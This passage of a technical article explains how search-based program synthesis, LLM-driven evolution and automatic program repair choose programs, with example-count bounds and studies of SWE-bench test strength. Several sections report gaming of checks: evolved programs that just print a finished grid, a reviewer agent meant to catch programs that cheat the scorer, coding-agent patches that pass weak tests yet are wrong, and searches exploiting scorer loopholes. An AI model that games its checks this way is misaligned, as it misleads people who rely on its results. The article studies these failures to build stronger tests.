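2. The proposer is the language model. Its prompt contains two programs from one island, the weaker one first, followed by the opening line of a new version for the model to complete.
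3. The scorer runs the new program and measures the result, here the size of the cap set. It discards programs that crash, run too long or break the rules.
4. Selection picks the programs for the next prompt, favouring high scores and short code.

After about a million samples from the model, FunSearch produced a program that builds a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any found before.

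AlphaEvolve, the 2025 successor to FunSearch, changes whole files of up to hundreds of lines instead of a single short function. It also uses stronger models and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), its prompt contains a description of the task, the parent program to improve, and some earlier programs with their scores. The model replies with some reasoning and a set of edits, each giving a passage of code to find and its replacement. The system applies the edits and runs the result. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only top-ranked correct programs go back into the database, and the ranking also preserves variety in features such as program length. Without a measure like this, the population tends to converge too early on one design. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery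 with Coding Agents* (2026) gives the same problem as the reason for using islands.

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on most of them and improved on several. The researchers usually had it evolve programs that search for an answer rather than programs that construct one directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far, so a single slow call to the language model could lead to millions of fast tests. On one of the easier problems, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but still beat the published result for a few dollars. AlphaEvolve sometimes did poorly when the score did not improve gradually as answers got better.

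People can sometimes fix that by redesigning the score. Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, to fill a grid with as many ones as possible without any three rows and three columns meeting only in ones. A grid either breaks this rule or doesn't, which gives the search little guidance, so they had each program produce two grids. The first had to obey the rule and was scored by its number of ones, with a bonus for equalling or beating the record. The second could break the rule and earned partial credit for breaking it less often than expected for a grid with that many ones. They established the maximum number of ones for three grid sizes where it had been unknown, at a cost of under $30 per size. However, selection also rewards programs that exploit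 any weakness in such a score.

### No step that looks for reasons

Bhan and colleagues give their search loop as pseudocode. The computer selects a program, has the model alter it, runs the new version, scores the two grids, and adds the program and its score to the population. After 100 rounds, it returns the top scorer. The loop never checks why a grid has so many ones. Seven programs reached the best possible value. Two of them did little more than print a finished grid, while others built the grid from a repeating pattern.

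In AlphaEvolve, the model writes out some reasoning with its edits, but the scorer runs only the code, so whether an edit is kept depends on its score, even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* adds a second agent that reads each candidate to reject programs that cheat the scorer, but a program can pass that review without anybody knowing why it works.

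The older methods record even less. A constraint solver returns values that satisfy the equations, and a version space lists pieces that reproduce the outputs. Bottom-up enumeration compares expressions only by their outputs on the examples, so it keeps the first expression it builds that outputs 0, 1, 4 and discards the others, whether or not the one it keeps is correct.

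## How many examples single out a program

However many examples of squaring a user supplies, infinitely many wrong programs still fit them. But if the search is limited to a finite set of programs, any program that still fits after enough examples is probably close to the target. A few hundred examples are often enough, even when there are far more candidate programs than examples.

### A bound from counting candidates

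A candidate is bad if it gives the wrong output on more than a fraction ε of the inputs the program will receive. A bad candidate therefore fits a randomly drawn example with probability below 1 − ε, and it fits m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m.

A hypothesis space H contains at most |H| bad candidates, where |H| is the number of candidates in it. The chance that at least one of them survives is no more than the sum of their separate chances:

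|H| · (1 − ε)^m ≤ |H| · e^(−εm)

Setting the right-hand side below a small risk δ and solving for m gives the bound:

m > (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

With probability at least 1 − δ, every program consistent with this many examples has a generalisation error of at most ε, so the bound holds for whichever one the search returns. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth published the result in 1987, and Wang, Baluta and colleagues built a working synthesizer around it in *SYNGUAR* (2021).

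The squaring grammar has 691,790 expressions with up to five operators, and the natural logarithm of that number is 13.45. Suppose a user wants an error of at most 5% (ε = 0.05) with 98% probability (δ = 0.02). The bound comes to 20 · (13.45 + 3.91) = 347.2, so 348 examples are enough.

Because the formula contains the logarithm of |H|, the number of examples needed grows slowly with the size of the space. There are far too many expressions with up to fifteen operators to test, but the bound for them is only 953 examples. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, that learning a short program takes few examples but finding it by going through all the candidates takes far too long. Reducing the error ε requires more additional examples than reducing the risk δ. Lowering δ from 2% to 0.02% adds 92 examples, while lowering ε from 5% to 1%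 multiplies the total by five.

For this grammar, 348 examples is far more than necessary if the inputs differ. An expression with five operators is a polynomial of degree at most six, so seven examples with different inputs identify it exactly. The bound is higher because its derivation uses only the number of candidates and has to cover every possible distribution of inputs, including ones where random draws keep repeating. If a user enters 0, 1 or 2 in 99% of cases, the overfitting formula from the first table has a 3% chance of fitting all 348 examples. The guarantee still holds, because a program that is wrong 1% of the time is within the 5% error rate the user accepted.

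The bound can also be useless. For all Boolean functions of seven inputs, it requires 1,853 examples, even though the truth table has only 128 rows. This fits the earlier finding that examples alone give no information about the rows a user leaves out.

### Where the examples have to come from

Multiplying 1 − ε by itself m times is correct only if each example is drawn independently from the inputs the program will run on. Spreadsheet users rarely choose examples this way. They fill in the first few rows, which may be sorted, or the ones they find easy. If the top 348 rows all contain positive numbers, `x` and the absolute value of `x` give the same outputs on those rows, and the bound doesn't apply to the negative numbers further down.

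The outputs in the examples must also be correct. Si and Zhang (2026), in *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, describe a user who wants first names and supplies "Ada Lovelace" → "Ada" and "Grace Hopper" → "Grace". If someone changes the second output to "Hopper", the rules "take the first word" and "take the second word" each fit one example. A synthesizer that tolerates errors may then choose the second rule and return "Turing" for "Alan Turing".

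Si and Zhang tested how much damage one changed output can do on eight small hand-made tasks. A deliberately chosen change made the synthesizer fail on every held-out input in all eight. Random typos succeeded in 10.3% of trials, and random replacements of about the same size as the deliberate ones in 16.7%. Only the examples on which the target program and a rival disagree protect the target, and an attacker needs to change about half of those, so a small set of examples gives little protection. They also tried dividing the examples into groups, synthesizing a program from each and taking a vote. This helped when most groups gave the right program to begin with, but on a public benchmark an attacker who knew the groups could reduce the accuracy to zero.

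### When the tests choose the program

Suppose somebody writes a program without seeing any tests, and it then passes 300 random ones. A program with an error rate above 1% would pass them all with probability below 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. This gives 95% confidence that the program's error rate is below about 1%.

Now suppose a computer runs all 691,790 expressions on the same 300 tests and keeps one that passes. Its score is just as perfect, but the bound on its error is

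(ln 691,790 + ln 20) / 300 ≈ 5.5%

This is a selection effect. A program with an error of 4% passes 300 random tests about five times in a million. The first program was a single attempt, so it had only one chance to pass by luck. Among nearly 700,000 candidates with that error, about three would pass on average, and the search could return any of them.

If the chosen program passes 300 new random tests that were not used to choose it, its error rate is again below about 1% with 95% confidence. But if it fails and the search uses those tests to pick a replacement, they no longer count as new tests for the replacement.

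Choosing among a few candidate programs raises the error bound only slightly. If five candidates are run on 300 new tests and one passes them all, the bound on its error rate is 1.5%. Singhal and colleagues use this approach with 200 examples. They give a language model 100 of them, and it generates up to five Python programs. They then run these programs on the other 100 examples and keep the one with the fewest errors, without giving the model the results. If that program makes no errors, its bound is 4.6%.

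CodeARC, a benchmark by Wei and colleagues, gives an idea of how often a program fits the examples a model has seen but is still wrong. Its hidden functions come from existing collections of programming exercises and are 2 to 74 lines long. A model starts with ten examples of each. OpenAI's o3-mini attempted every function twice, once with its name and once without, and 67.6% of its first programs fitted the ten examples. 38.9% also passed the benchmark's testing tool, so more than two-fifths of the programs that fitted were wrong on at least one input. The tool looks for failures instead of drawing inputs at random, so this fraction isn't an estimate of the programs' generalisation error.

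### Counting the programs that are left

The bound is hard to use in practice because |H| may be infinite. Wang and colleagues' tool SynGuar solves this by first collecting some examples and counting the programs that still fit. It then treats these programs as the hypothesis space and collects as many new examples as the bound requires for a space of that size. The old examples don't count towards this number, because the tool has already used them to select the programs.

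Counting the remaining programs is easy if the synthesizer stores them as a version space. It adds the counts of alternative parts and multiplies the counts of parts that go together. It doesn't matter if the result is too high, since the synthesizer then collects more examples than it needs.

In the main illustration, the task is to put commas between the first four words of a string, so that "R 3 6VCs Q" becomes "R,3,6VCs,Q". The inputs are random strings. The first two inputs both have their first separator after two characters, so the synthesizer returned a program that copies the first two characters instead of the first word. Its programs still overfitted after nine examples. The table shows how the number of examples required fell, for an error of at most 5% with 98% probability.

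| Examples seen | Programs that fit | New examples needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10^42 | 2,018 | 2,019 |
| 2 | about 10^20 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| 3 | about 10^12 | about 630 | about 630 |
| 4 | 304,128 | 331 | 335 |
| 6 | 864 | 214 | 220 |
| 8 | 144 | 178 | 186 |
| 11 | 36 | 150 | 161 |
| 12 | 18 | 137 | 149 |

SynGuar stopped counting candidate programs after 12 examples and then required 137 more examples. Wang and colleagues prove that their stopping rule uses at most twice as many examples as the best possible stopping point.

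The 18 remaining programs need 137 further examples. Even a single remaining program would need 79, because the language might not contain the target, and then that program would be wrong too. If the user knew that the language contained the target, a single remaining program would have to be correct on every input that matters.

The researchers added SynGuar to two synthesizers of text-processing programs. They tested one on 16 tasks of the kind spreadsheet users have, such as changing the format of a date, and ran each task 32 times. They tested the other on 59 tasks from a 2019 synthesis competition and ran each three times. They counted a task as solved only if every run produced a program equivalent to the target, and they checked equivalence partly by hand.

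| | Spreadsheet-style tasks | Competition tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with SynGuar | 14 of 16 | 53 of 59 |
| Average number of examples | 197 | 357 |
| Solved without it, four random examples | 0 of 16 | 33 of 59 |
| Solved without it, the benchmark's own examples | not applicable | 36 of 59 |
| Correct single runs with SynGuar | 481 of 512 | 159 of 177 |
| Correct single runs without it, four random examples | 176 of 512 | 121 of 177 |

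The score of 0 out of 16 understates the ordinary synthesizer's ability, since it got about a third of its single runs right but no task right 32 times in a row. The comparison is also between four examples and about two hundred, so it mainly shows that the extra examples help. The researchers kept only those of the competition's 100 tasks whose targets their language and search could handle.

Hardly any spreadsheet user would type in 197 answers. The method is more practical when the oracle is a program that can supply hundreds of answers, as in reverse engineering. But the guarantee then applies to the random strings the tool generated, which may be quite different from real inputs.

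The synthesizer also needs more examples when it considers more complicated programs. For one competition task, 213 examples were enough to choose among programs without conditions. Choosing among programs with one if-then-else would have taken about 1,300, and among those with two about 2,400. The synthesizer therefore starts with programs without conditions and tries programs with conditions only if none of the simpler ones fit.

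### Weighting candidates instead of counting them

Trying the simplest group first is a rough kind of prior. The synthesizer also gives each of the three groups a third of the permitted risk δ, and the same can be done for individual programs. The original derivation gives every candidate an equal share, δ/|H|. Suppose instead that the share of a program f is p(f)·δ, where p(f) is its weight under a prior and all the weights add up to 1. If f has an error above ε, it survives m examples with a probability below e^(−εm). This is no more than its share once εm reaches ln(1/p(f)) + ln(1/δ). The shares add up to δ, so with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every consistent program satisfies

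error(f) ≤ (ln(1/p(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / m

Chan and Cotterell prove this version of the bound. If all candidates have equal weight, ln(1/p(f)) equals ln|H|. With unequal weights, the space can be infinite. The designer has to fix the weights before seeing the examples, since otherwise they could give all the weight to whichever program happened to fit.

For the squaring grammar, a designer could give half the weight to expressions with no operators, a quarter to those with one, an eighth to those with two and so on, and divide each portion equally among its expressions. There are 12 expressions with one operator, so `x*x` has a weight of 1/48. By this bound, `x*x` needs 156 examples for an error of at most 5% with 98% probability, compared with 348 before. The overfitting formula has five operators and a weight of about 1 in 42 million, so it needs 430 examples.

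The bound holds for any prior. However, a badly chosen prior increases the number of examples needed to single out the target program, and with fewer examples the search may choose a wrong program that has more weight.

#### Short programs

Preferring short programs can produce the wrong program when the target has exceptions that the examples don't show. The rule that years divisible by 4 are leap years is correct for every year from 1901 to 2099, so a shortest-first search won't return the full rule, no matter how many examples it gets from that period. The short rule is wrong for 2100, but that error may never matter to someone who only handles dates of living people.

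How short a program is also depends on the language. Adding a squaring operator to the example grammar shortens x^16 from fifteen operators to four. This lowers the bound for a search up to that length from 953 examples to 298, even though the user wants the same function.

Singhal and colleagues give a version of the bound for programs of L symbols from an alphabet Σ, in which L·ln|Σ| replaces ln|H|, with a small extra term because nobody knows L in advance. They calculated it for a program that tells whether the number of 1s among ten particular bits is odd or even. With 100,000 examples, the bound on the error was 0.5% with length measured in characters and 0.2% with length measured in Python's own words and symbols. A program's lengths in two general-purpose languages can differ by at most the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other. But an interpreter is much longer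 than most programs that people want to find from examples, so this limit is little help in practice.

#### Learned rankings

A designer can learn the weights from tasks people have already solved, rather than basing them on length. Wang and colleagues mention several systems that rank programs this way, and point out that none has a guarantee about generalisation.

A learned ranking can go wrong when a user's task differs from those in the training data. One trained on American spreadsheets would probably favor a program that interprets 03/04/2026 as 4 March. For a British user who means 3 April, the ranking would pick the wrong program until an example contained a day above 12. A shortest-first search would have no basis for choosing between the two interpretations.

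#### Language models

A language model assigns a probability to every text, including every program, so it can serve as a prior over Python programs. Its probabilities also reflect what people tend to write. On CodeARC, giving o3-mini the functions' names raised its success rate from 52.7% to 59.5%.

A program with a small weight needs some extra examples but far more search. If its weight is 1 in 1,000, it needs 217 examples for the usual 5% error and 98% confidence, and a model that samples programs in proportion to their weight produces it about once in 1,000 attempts. If its weight is 1 in a trillion, it needs 631 examples but about a trillion attempts.

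In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, GPT-5-Thinking with access to tools got a perfect score on 10 of 13 tasks, each with inputs of length 100. These included recognizing palindromes and prime numbers, and finding the parity of ten bits hidden among a hundred. Neural networks trained directly on the same 200 examples stayed near 50% on the parity tasks, no better than guessing. However, GPT-5-Thinking without tools scored only 50.4% on the ten-bit parity task. This suggests that it succeeded on that task by running calculations on the examples, and not just by having a good idea of which programs are likely.

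Two of the tasks show the limits of such a prior. In one, the model had to say whether a number would be prime after adding 47. It scored 80.6%, compared with 100% on ordinary primes. The target program is hardly longer than an ordinary primality test, but people rarely write it. In the other, the answer depended on SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input. Python includes SHA-256, so the target is short and a couple of hundred examples should be enough to recognize it. But no method did noticeably better than guessing, because the outputs don't indicate which program to try.

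### Choosing which inputs to ask about

In the comma task, the ninth and tenth examples eliminated no programs. Random examples become wasteful once only a few kinds of program are left, so it is better to choose the inputs if the oracle can give the output for any input.

Suppose a search for the squaring program has seen 0→0 and 1→1, and has four programs left with equal weights.

| Next input | `x` | `x*x` | `x*x*x` | `x*((x−1)*(x−1)+1)` | Expected information |
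|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 1.5 bits |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 15 | 2 bits |

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Asking about 1 again gives no new information. Asking about 2 may leave two programs, but asking about 3 leaves only one, whatever the answer is.

The models in the original CodeARC tests selected inputs on which to run the hidden function. They started with ten examples, could see up to 30 in total, and could submit a program to the testing tool twice. If the program failed, the tool returned an input that exposed the error. In one case, the hidden function checked whether all the elements of a list were different. The model's program compared the elements in pairs and fitted the given examples. The tool then found a list that crashed the hidden function but not the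 model's program. From the error message, the model inferred that the hidden function put the elements in a Python set, which accepts only certain kinds of object. Random draws can easily miss such an input.

More examples alone made only a modest difference. Wei and colleagues report that o3-mini solved 51.3% of the functions when allowed 10 examples, 53.8% with 20 and 56.1% with 30. When allowed 30, it typically used only about 16.

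#### The query rule and its bound

Chan and Cotterell replace the model's own choice of questions with a calculation:

1. A language model sees the starting examples and writes 64 programs. The computer also has 64 test inputs, without answers, that represent the inputs the program is meant to handle.
2. The computer runs every program on every test input and groups the programs that give the same outputs. Each group's weight is the total weight of its programs.
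3. If one group has more than half the weight, the search returns a program from it and stops.
4. Otherwise, the computer picks the test input with the highest expected information, asks the oracle for its output, drops the programs that predicted something else and goes back to step 3. If too few useful programs are left, the model writes new ones.

Expected information here means the average reduction in entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For groups with weights w, entropy equals −Σ w·log₂ w. Since each program predicts exactly one output per input, the reduction equals the entropy of the predicted outputs. The computer therefore requests the correct output for the input on which the programs' predictions differ most.

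The number of questions has a simple bound. Suppose every answer is certain to give at least γ bits, which means that no predicted output ever has more than 2^(−γ) of the weight. After each answer, the programs that remain had at most that share, so the target's share grows by a factor of at least 2^γ. If its group starts with a weight of p, which is at most one half, the search stops after at most

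⌊(1/γ) · log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

questions, where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 1/1,000 and one bit per answer, that is nine. Random examples would require 217 answers for a program with that weight. The search still needs 217 test inputs for the same 5% guarantee, but the oracle has to answer only nine of them. With the 64 inputs in the experiments, the guarantee would be much weaker, an error of about 15% at 95% confidence.

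This holds only if the search stops at the right group. Chan and Cotterell prove that the search returns a wrong group exactly when that group started with more weight than the target's group and fits every answer so far.

#### What the questions gained

They compared the method with the original CodeARC procedure on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, starting from either one or ten examples. Accuracy rose most for Olmo3-7B starting from ten examples, from 11.3% to 33.2%. The number of examples needed fell most for Qwen2.5-7B starting from one, from an average of 19.5 to 9.0, and its accuracy also improved. Qwen2.5-32B had the highest accuracy, 41.5%, up from 29.9% with the original procedure. Only Ministral-8B got worse, falling from 23.9% to 17.0% when it started from one example. The new method doesn't use the two submissions to the testing tool that the original procedure allows,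 but it calls the language model 32 to 78 times per problem instead of 5 to 10.

Which questions the computer asked made surprisingly little difference. With random questions, every model's accuracy was within six percentage points of its accuracy with the best rule for choosing them, and choosing by rule saved only about one example per problem. Having answers did help, since when the models wrote about as many programs but asked no questions, Qwen2.5-32B reached 22.4% instead of 34.2%, and four of the other five models also did significantly worse. A person who has to supply the answers may welcome giving one fewer, but most of the benefit comes from writing many programs and using a few answers to choose between them.

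The main limit is the prior. If it were well calibrated, a group with 70% of the weight would be right about 70% of the time, but in all six models the heaviest group was right far less often than its weight implied. This is especially harmful because the search stops as soon as one group has more than half the weight. If a wrong group starts with 60%, the search returns it without making any queries. Runs that started with one example and returned a program had seen only 2.3 to 2.7 examples on average, including the first.

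Depending on the model, 34% to 63% of the runs that started with one example settled on a wrong program. In another 13% to 49%, the model never wrote a program that fitted all the answers. At most 1% ran out of questions, so raising the limit would hardly have helped. In a smaller test on three of the models, accuracy rose with the number of programs written per round and was still rising at 256. These models are small by current standards, and a stronger one might write the right program more often. Chan and Cotterell also note that the benchmark's functions may not be those people find most plausible, so the same priors might be better calibrated for what real users want.

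## Programs that pass every test and are still wrong

Some of the best measurements of how often a program passes its tests and is still wrong come from automatic program repair, in which a computer searches for a change to a faulty program that makes all its tests pass. Researchers try this on bugs that developers have already fixed, so they can compare the result with a correct version.

The search starts from the faulty program and a test suite, a set of inputs with their correct outputs. At least one test fails because of the bug. The others already pass and help detect changes that break something else. Each candidate is a *patch*, a small change to the source code, and the hypothesis space contains every patch the system can build. The repair literature calls a patch *plausible* if it passes all the tests, which is the same as being consistent. A plausible patch is correct only if the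 repaired program also does what its developers intended on inputs that no test covers.

### Early repair systems

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness* (2015), Qi, Long, Achour and Rinard reran patches from early repair systems. According to *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), some of those patches failed the checks they had supposedly passed, and others passed but broke the program in other ways. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016), Long and Rinard add that most patches from GenProg and two similar systems deleted functionality. Such a patch can pass if the tests check that the program no longer crashes but not that the deleted feature works. By their count, GenProg correctly repaired one of 69 real bugs.

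Smith and others (2015), whose study Wu and colleagues also review, graded repairs with tests that hadn't been used to create them. They found overfitting in patches written by novice programmers as well as in automatically generated ones.

### Why richer spaces gave fewer correct patches

Long and Rinard then studied two newer systems of their own, SPR and Prophet, on the same 69 bugs, which come from eight large open-source programs. Both systems work in three steps:

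1. They run the tests and rank the program's statements by suspicion. A statement ranks high if many failing tests execute it and few passing tests do.
2. They apply a fixed set of changes to the top-ranked statements. For example, they turn `if (C)` into `if (C && P)`, where P is a new condition such as "this variable equals 0", or they replace one variable with another.
3. They test the resulting patches in order of priority. SPR uses hand-written rules for the order, while Prophet learns from human developers' past patches which kinds of change tend to be correct.

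The researchers varied the hypothesis space by using the top 100, 200, 300 or 2,000 statements, with or without richer conditions, and with or without richer replacement expressions. That makes 16 spaces for each bug and 1,104 in total. For 45 bugs, none of the spaces contained a correct patch. The researchers ran both systems on every space for the other 24 bugs, which took 768 runs of up to 12 hours each.

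Correct patches were very rare. For 15 of the 24 bugs, no search space contained more than one correct patch, and the most for any bug was four. In most of the programs, wrong patches that passed every test outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one. The exception was the PHP interpreter, where the ratio was only tens to one. It has 8,471 tests, more than ten times as many as any of the other programs.

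If a search space contains one correct patch and w wrong ones that pass every test, a system that tries them in random order reaches the correct one first with probability 1/(w + 1), or about 0.3% when w is 300. Prophet reached the correct patch first for 15 of the 19 bugs with a correct patch in its standard search space, so most of its success must have come from its prior.

The largest space contained correct patches for five more bugs, but both systems found fewer of them.

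| | Prophet, standard space | Prophet, largest space | SPR, standard space | SPR, largest space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs with a correct patch in the space | 19 | 24 | 19 | 24 |
| Correct patch passed first | 15 | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| Wrong patch passed first | 4 | 11 | 7 | 9 |
| Time ran out before any patch passed | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 |

Part of the loss was due to time, because the average space outside PHP grew from about 46,000 patch templates to 574,000, and each template can produce several patches. The other cause was that wrong patches passed the tests before the system reached the correct one. For example, adding only the richer conditions to the standard space brought no new bug within reach, but Prophet found about four times as many passing patches outside PHP (10,968 instead of 2,564). The number of bugs for which the correct patch came first fell from 15 to 11.

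### Stronger tests for coding agents

Researchers now usually test automatic repair on SWE-bench. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) describes it as 2,294 tasks from 12 widely used Python projects. In each task, a coding agent gets the project's code and a bug report or feature request, and writes a patch. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people screened for quality.

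The agent never sees the tests that grade its patch, so it can't use them to choose among its own attempts. This avoids most of the selection effect that makes a perfect score misleading for a program found by search. But the tests aren't a random sample of the inputs the program will receive. They come from the change that originally fixed the bug and were written to confirm that one fix.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduced stronger tests and used them to recheck 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

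OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the new tests after reading the task, the developers' fix and the existing tests. It then loosened any new tests that depended on details of that fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. Another program identified the lines of code that affect the changed lines or depend on them, and GPT-5 added tests for any of those lines that no test had yet run.

In the second stage, GPT-5 wrote deliberately wrong patches that had to pass the original tests. In one task, the data format used "NO" to mark a missing value, in any mix of upper and lower case. The wrong patch recognised "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passed because the original tests used only the first two spellings. Three language models voted on whether each patch behaved differently from the developers' fix. If it did and still passed the new tests, GPT-5 wrote another test to catch it. If a patch was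 equivalent to the fix but failed a test, GPT-5 loosened that test.

The final tests caught at least one wrong patch on 251 of the 500 tasks. The first batch of extra tests had caught one on 190, before the search for unexecuted lines or the use of deliberately wrong patches. Harder tasks didn't have better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark, the agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on Verified.

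#### A patch that fails on an empty tuple

An agent running Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote one of the rejected patches. It was for Sphinx, a documentation generator that sometimes has to turn Python's internal representation of code back into text. Python stores the 1 and 2 in `A[1, 2]` as a tuple, a fixed sequence of values. The patch separated the values with commas and left off the tuple's parentheses, which gives the right text for `A[1, 2]`.

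But when the tuple was empty, the patch had no values to write, so it turned `A[()]` into `A[]`, which is not valid Python. The developers' fix leaves off the parentheses only if the tuple contains something. None of the original tests included an empty tuple, so both versions passed.

#### Whether the new tests are fair

The Sphinx patch is clearly wrong, but some of the other rejections are debatable. One task was to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The new method uses an environment variable, which has to be text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, but 25 of the agents' patches don't, so they fail a new test that uses a whole number as the password. They would also fail for anyone whose settings contain such a password, but the request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, includes nothing about passwords that aren't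 text.

The researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found unfair ones in 53. For example, one test required a displayed value to be cut to 42 characters because the project's own fix did so, although the bug report had set no limit. They corrected these tests, and the 19.78% includes the corrected versions. Leaving out all 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2% of the original total. Even this lower figure depends on the researchers' own judgement of which tests are fair. Like the results from CodeARC's testing tool, neither figure is a generalisation error, because GPT-5 designed the tests to find failures.

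### Tests that reject correct programs

A bug often has several correct fixes. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches judged correct. Of these, 45 differed in text from the developers' own patches, and some changed a different part of the program. A test written around one fix can reject the others. Such a test is *overspecified*, meaning it requires something the task doesn't.

OpenAI tried to exclude these tests when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three people rated each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 in which they found no major problems. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) summarises two audits by OpenAI that found many remaining problems. The first, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), examined the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve. At least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct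 programs. Because this audit covered only tasks that were hard for o3, the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the 500 are affected.

The second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), covered all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated check flagged 27.4% of them as broken, and human reviewers judged 34.1% broken. Overly strict tests were among the main causes.

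Aggarwal and Hu had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, look for overspecified tests. Each model read a task and its tests, then judged whether the tests would accept every correct fix that competent developers might reasonably write if they knew the code but hadn't seen the tests or the original fix. The researchers flagged a task only if both models judged that the tests would reject some of these fixes. On 206 tasks where earlier evidence indicated whether the tests were overspecified, this method flagged 89% of those with overspecified tests and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The Pro figure is less certain because all the sound tasks among the 206 came from Verified.

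In one flagged task, users of pylint, a tool that checks Python code, asked for it to stop storing data in their home folder and to follow a published standard, which puts the data in `~/.local/share`. The test accepts only the system's cache folder. None of the 30 best submissions passed, and at least some failed because they used the location named in the request.

The top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the rest. Flagged tasks might just be harder, so this gap alone doesn't show that the failed patches were correct. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests, requiring that the new versions still reject the unrepaired program and accept the developers' fix. They then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the grading tests, and 61% passed.

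Loosening any test lets more patches through, so the researchers also had the model loosen tests on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. On these tasks, 29% of the patches that had failed the original tests passed the loosened ones, and most of those came from five tasks. When the model was allowed to leave the tests unchanged, it did so for all 79 tasks. But the model was also one of the two judges, so this agreement wasn't fully independent. Its loosened tests can also be too weak. For example, the new pylint test would accept `/tmp/pylint`, a temporary-file location that nothing in the request supports.

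### Correcting both errors

The agent TRAE, running ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code, has an official score of 78.8% on SWE-bench Verified. The same patches score 62.2% with the stronger tests of Yu and colleagues and 87.8% with the loosened tests of Aggarwal and Hu. Aggarwal and Hu describe such gains as upper bounds. The two corrections can't simply be added, because a patch that passes a loosened test may still fail a stronger one.

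Tests that reject more wrong programs can also reject more correct ones. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often tests written by coding agents accept wrong patches and how often they reject correct ones. For each of 619 tasks, an agent wrote tests, and the researchers ran them on an average of 45 correct patches and 89 wrong ones.

| Model | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with no mistakes |
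|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

"Correct" here means passing the official tests, so any mistakes in those tests affect the scores, although Lu and colleagues removed tasks whose official tests looked too weak or too narrow. In one task on the web server Caddy, the official tests check the order of a list of addresses, but GPT-5.6-sol's tests accept any order. GPT-5.6-sol's tests also require an error message for an empty setting, which the official tests don't. The request didn't mention either point, so both sets of tests rely on assumptions about what it meant.

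How useful such tests are for choosing patches depends on how many of the patches are correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patches are correct. At the average rates in the table, GPT-5.6-sol's tests would accept 50 correct patches and about 103 wrong ones, so only about a third of the accepted patches would be correct. If 500 of the 1,000 were correct, about four-fifths of the accepted patches would be correct.

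### When the search exploits the scorer

A search guided by a score can also favour programs that exploit a mistake in the scorer. A program's score reflects its real quality plus any measurement error, so selecting the highest scores favours errors that inflate the score as well as real quality. An evolutionary search builds new programs from the ones it selects, so later programs can inherit a loophole that first appeared by accident and exploit it more.

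Suppose a search must find a function that is never negative between 0 and 1 and has the lowest possible average there. The correct answer is the constant 0. But if the scorer checks for negative values only at 0 and 1, the formula `x*(x−1)` passes, because it is zero at both points. It is negative everywhere between them, with an average of −1/6. Multiplying it by 600 lowers the average to −100, and larger multiples lower it further. The scorer would therefore rank these formulas above the correct answer, and rank them higher the more they violate the rule.

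Adding a check at ½ rules out this formula, but the search can multiply it by (x−½)² to get one that is zero at all three points and still negative between them. Extra checks make a loophole harder to find but don't necessarily remove it. For polynomials, a better scorer would use calculus to find the lowest value on the whole interval.

The code that runs the tests can also be faulty. In the early repair experiments that Wu and colleagues review, some test scripts checked a weak substitute for the program's output. The PHP experiments used the patched interpreter to help judge its own tests, so a patch could change the verdict as well as the behaviour being tested. To prevent this, the code that judges the result has to run separately from the code that the search can change.

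In AlphaEvolve, the user typically writes the scorer. Georgiev and colleagues found in their tests that the choice of scorer strongly affects AlphaEvolve's performance and the quality of its results. If the result is a mathematical object, such as a graph or an arrangement of points, other people can check it with stricter code, even if they don't understand the program that found it.

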